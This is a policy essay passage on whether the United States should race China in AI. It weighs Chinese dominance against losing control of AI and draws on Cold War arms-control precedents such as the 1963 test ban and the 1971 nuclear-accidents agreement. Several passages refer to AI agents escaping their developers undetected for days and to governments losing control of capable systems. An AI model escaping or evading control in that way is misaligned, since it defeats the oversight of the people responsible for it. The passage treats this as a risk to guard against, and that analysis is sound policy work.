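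People can agree about whether Chinese dominance or losing control of AI would be worse and still disagree about whether the United States should race. Suppose that racing instead of slowing down lowers the chance of Chinese dominance by 10 percentage points but raises the chance of losing control by 5. The United States should then race only if Chinese dominance would be more than half as bad as losing control. But if China would keep racing whatever the United States did, slowing down might reduce the chance of losing control by only 1 point. Racing would then be better even if Chinese dominance were only a fifth as bad as losing control. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether China would slow down if the United States did. If both countries could slow down together and check on each other, each could reduce one risk without raising the other as much.

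Most governments would like to guard against both AI and rival states. The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* proposes three overlapping circles of cooperation, because different tasks need different members. The first would consist of core partners defending themselves against hostile uses of AI, the second of countries that produce AI, and the third of anyone worried about the risks. Taken literally, the second circle would include China, which is also a likely target of the first circle's defences. The core partners would then have to decide how much they could tell China about a dangerous model without revealing what their own models can do.

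States can most easily compete and cooperate at the same time when safety measures sacrifice little competitive advantage. The United States can restrict chip exports and still warn China about an escaped AI agent, or help it keep biological weapons from terrorists. Slowing down is harder because a company or country that pauses for six months gives its rivals six months to catch up. Bessent's policy of competing while talking is therefore reasonable for measures that sacrifice little advantage, but it has not yet dealt with slowing down.

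### What rivals managed after the Cuban missile crisis

The United States and the Soviet Union showed that rivals can limit a shared danger without becoming allies. In October 1962 they came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. American officials needed nearly twelve hours during the crisis to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line, which opened that August.

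In the same month, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because the three could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. Tests in the atmosphere needed no inspectors, because they spread radioactive material that other countries could detect. None of the three governments tested a weapon above ground again.

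A 1971 agreement is an even closer parallel to the AI incident channel. Each superpower promised to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained event that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. Unlike the AI announcement, the agreement specified what kind of incident required a warning.

The United States and the Soviet Union remained enemies. Both carried out more nuclear tests after the 1963 test ban treaty, all underground, than they had before it. The Soviet arsenal grew from a few thousand warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The treaty also strained both alliances. France refused to sign it, and China, by then quarrelling with Moscow, denounced it and tested its first bomb in 1964. Kennedy and Khrushchev evidently thought a limited agreement with each other was worth angering some of their allies.

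This is good evidence that the incident channel could work and that the American coalition could survive it, but much weaker evidence that the United States and China could agree to slow AI. The test ban required little of either side, because both could keep developing weapons by testing underground, and AI developers have no obvious equivalent to underground testing. Outsiders could detect a forbidden nuclear test from abroad, but they would struggle to tell what model a company was training inside a data centre. Governments also owned the bombs and earned nothing from testing them, whereas private companies train AI models and hope to make a great deal of money from them.

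Warheads also don't move on their own, and an officer reporting a nuclear accident in 1971 would usually have known which weapon was involved. An AI developer may not find out for days that an agent has escaped, and can't report the escape until it does.

Kennedy and Khrushchev also reached their agreements after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened them both, and Trump and Xi have shared no such experience with AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that military AI mistakes would keep killing people until a catastrophic one made everyone reconsider. The missile crisis ended without a war, so both governments survived to learn from it. Governments that lose control of a highly capable AI system might not get that chance.
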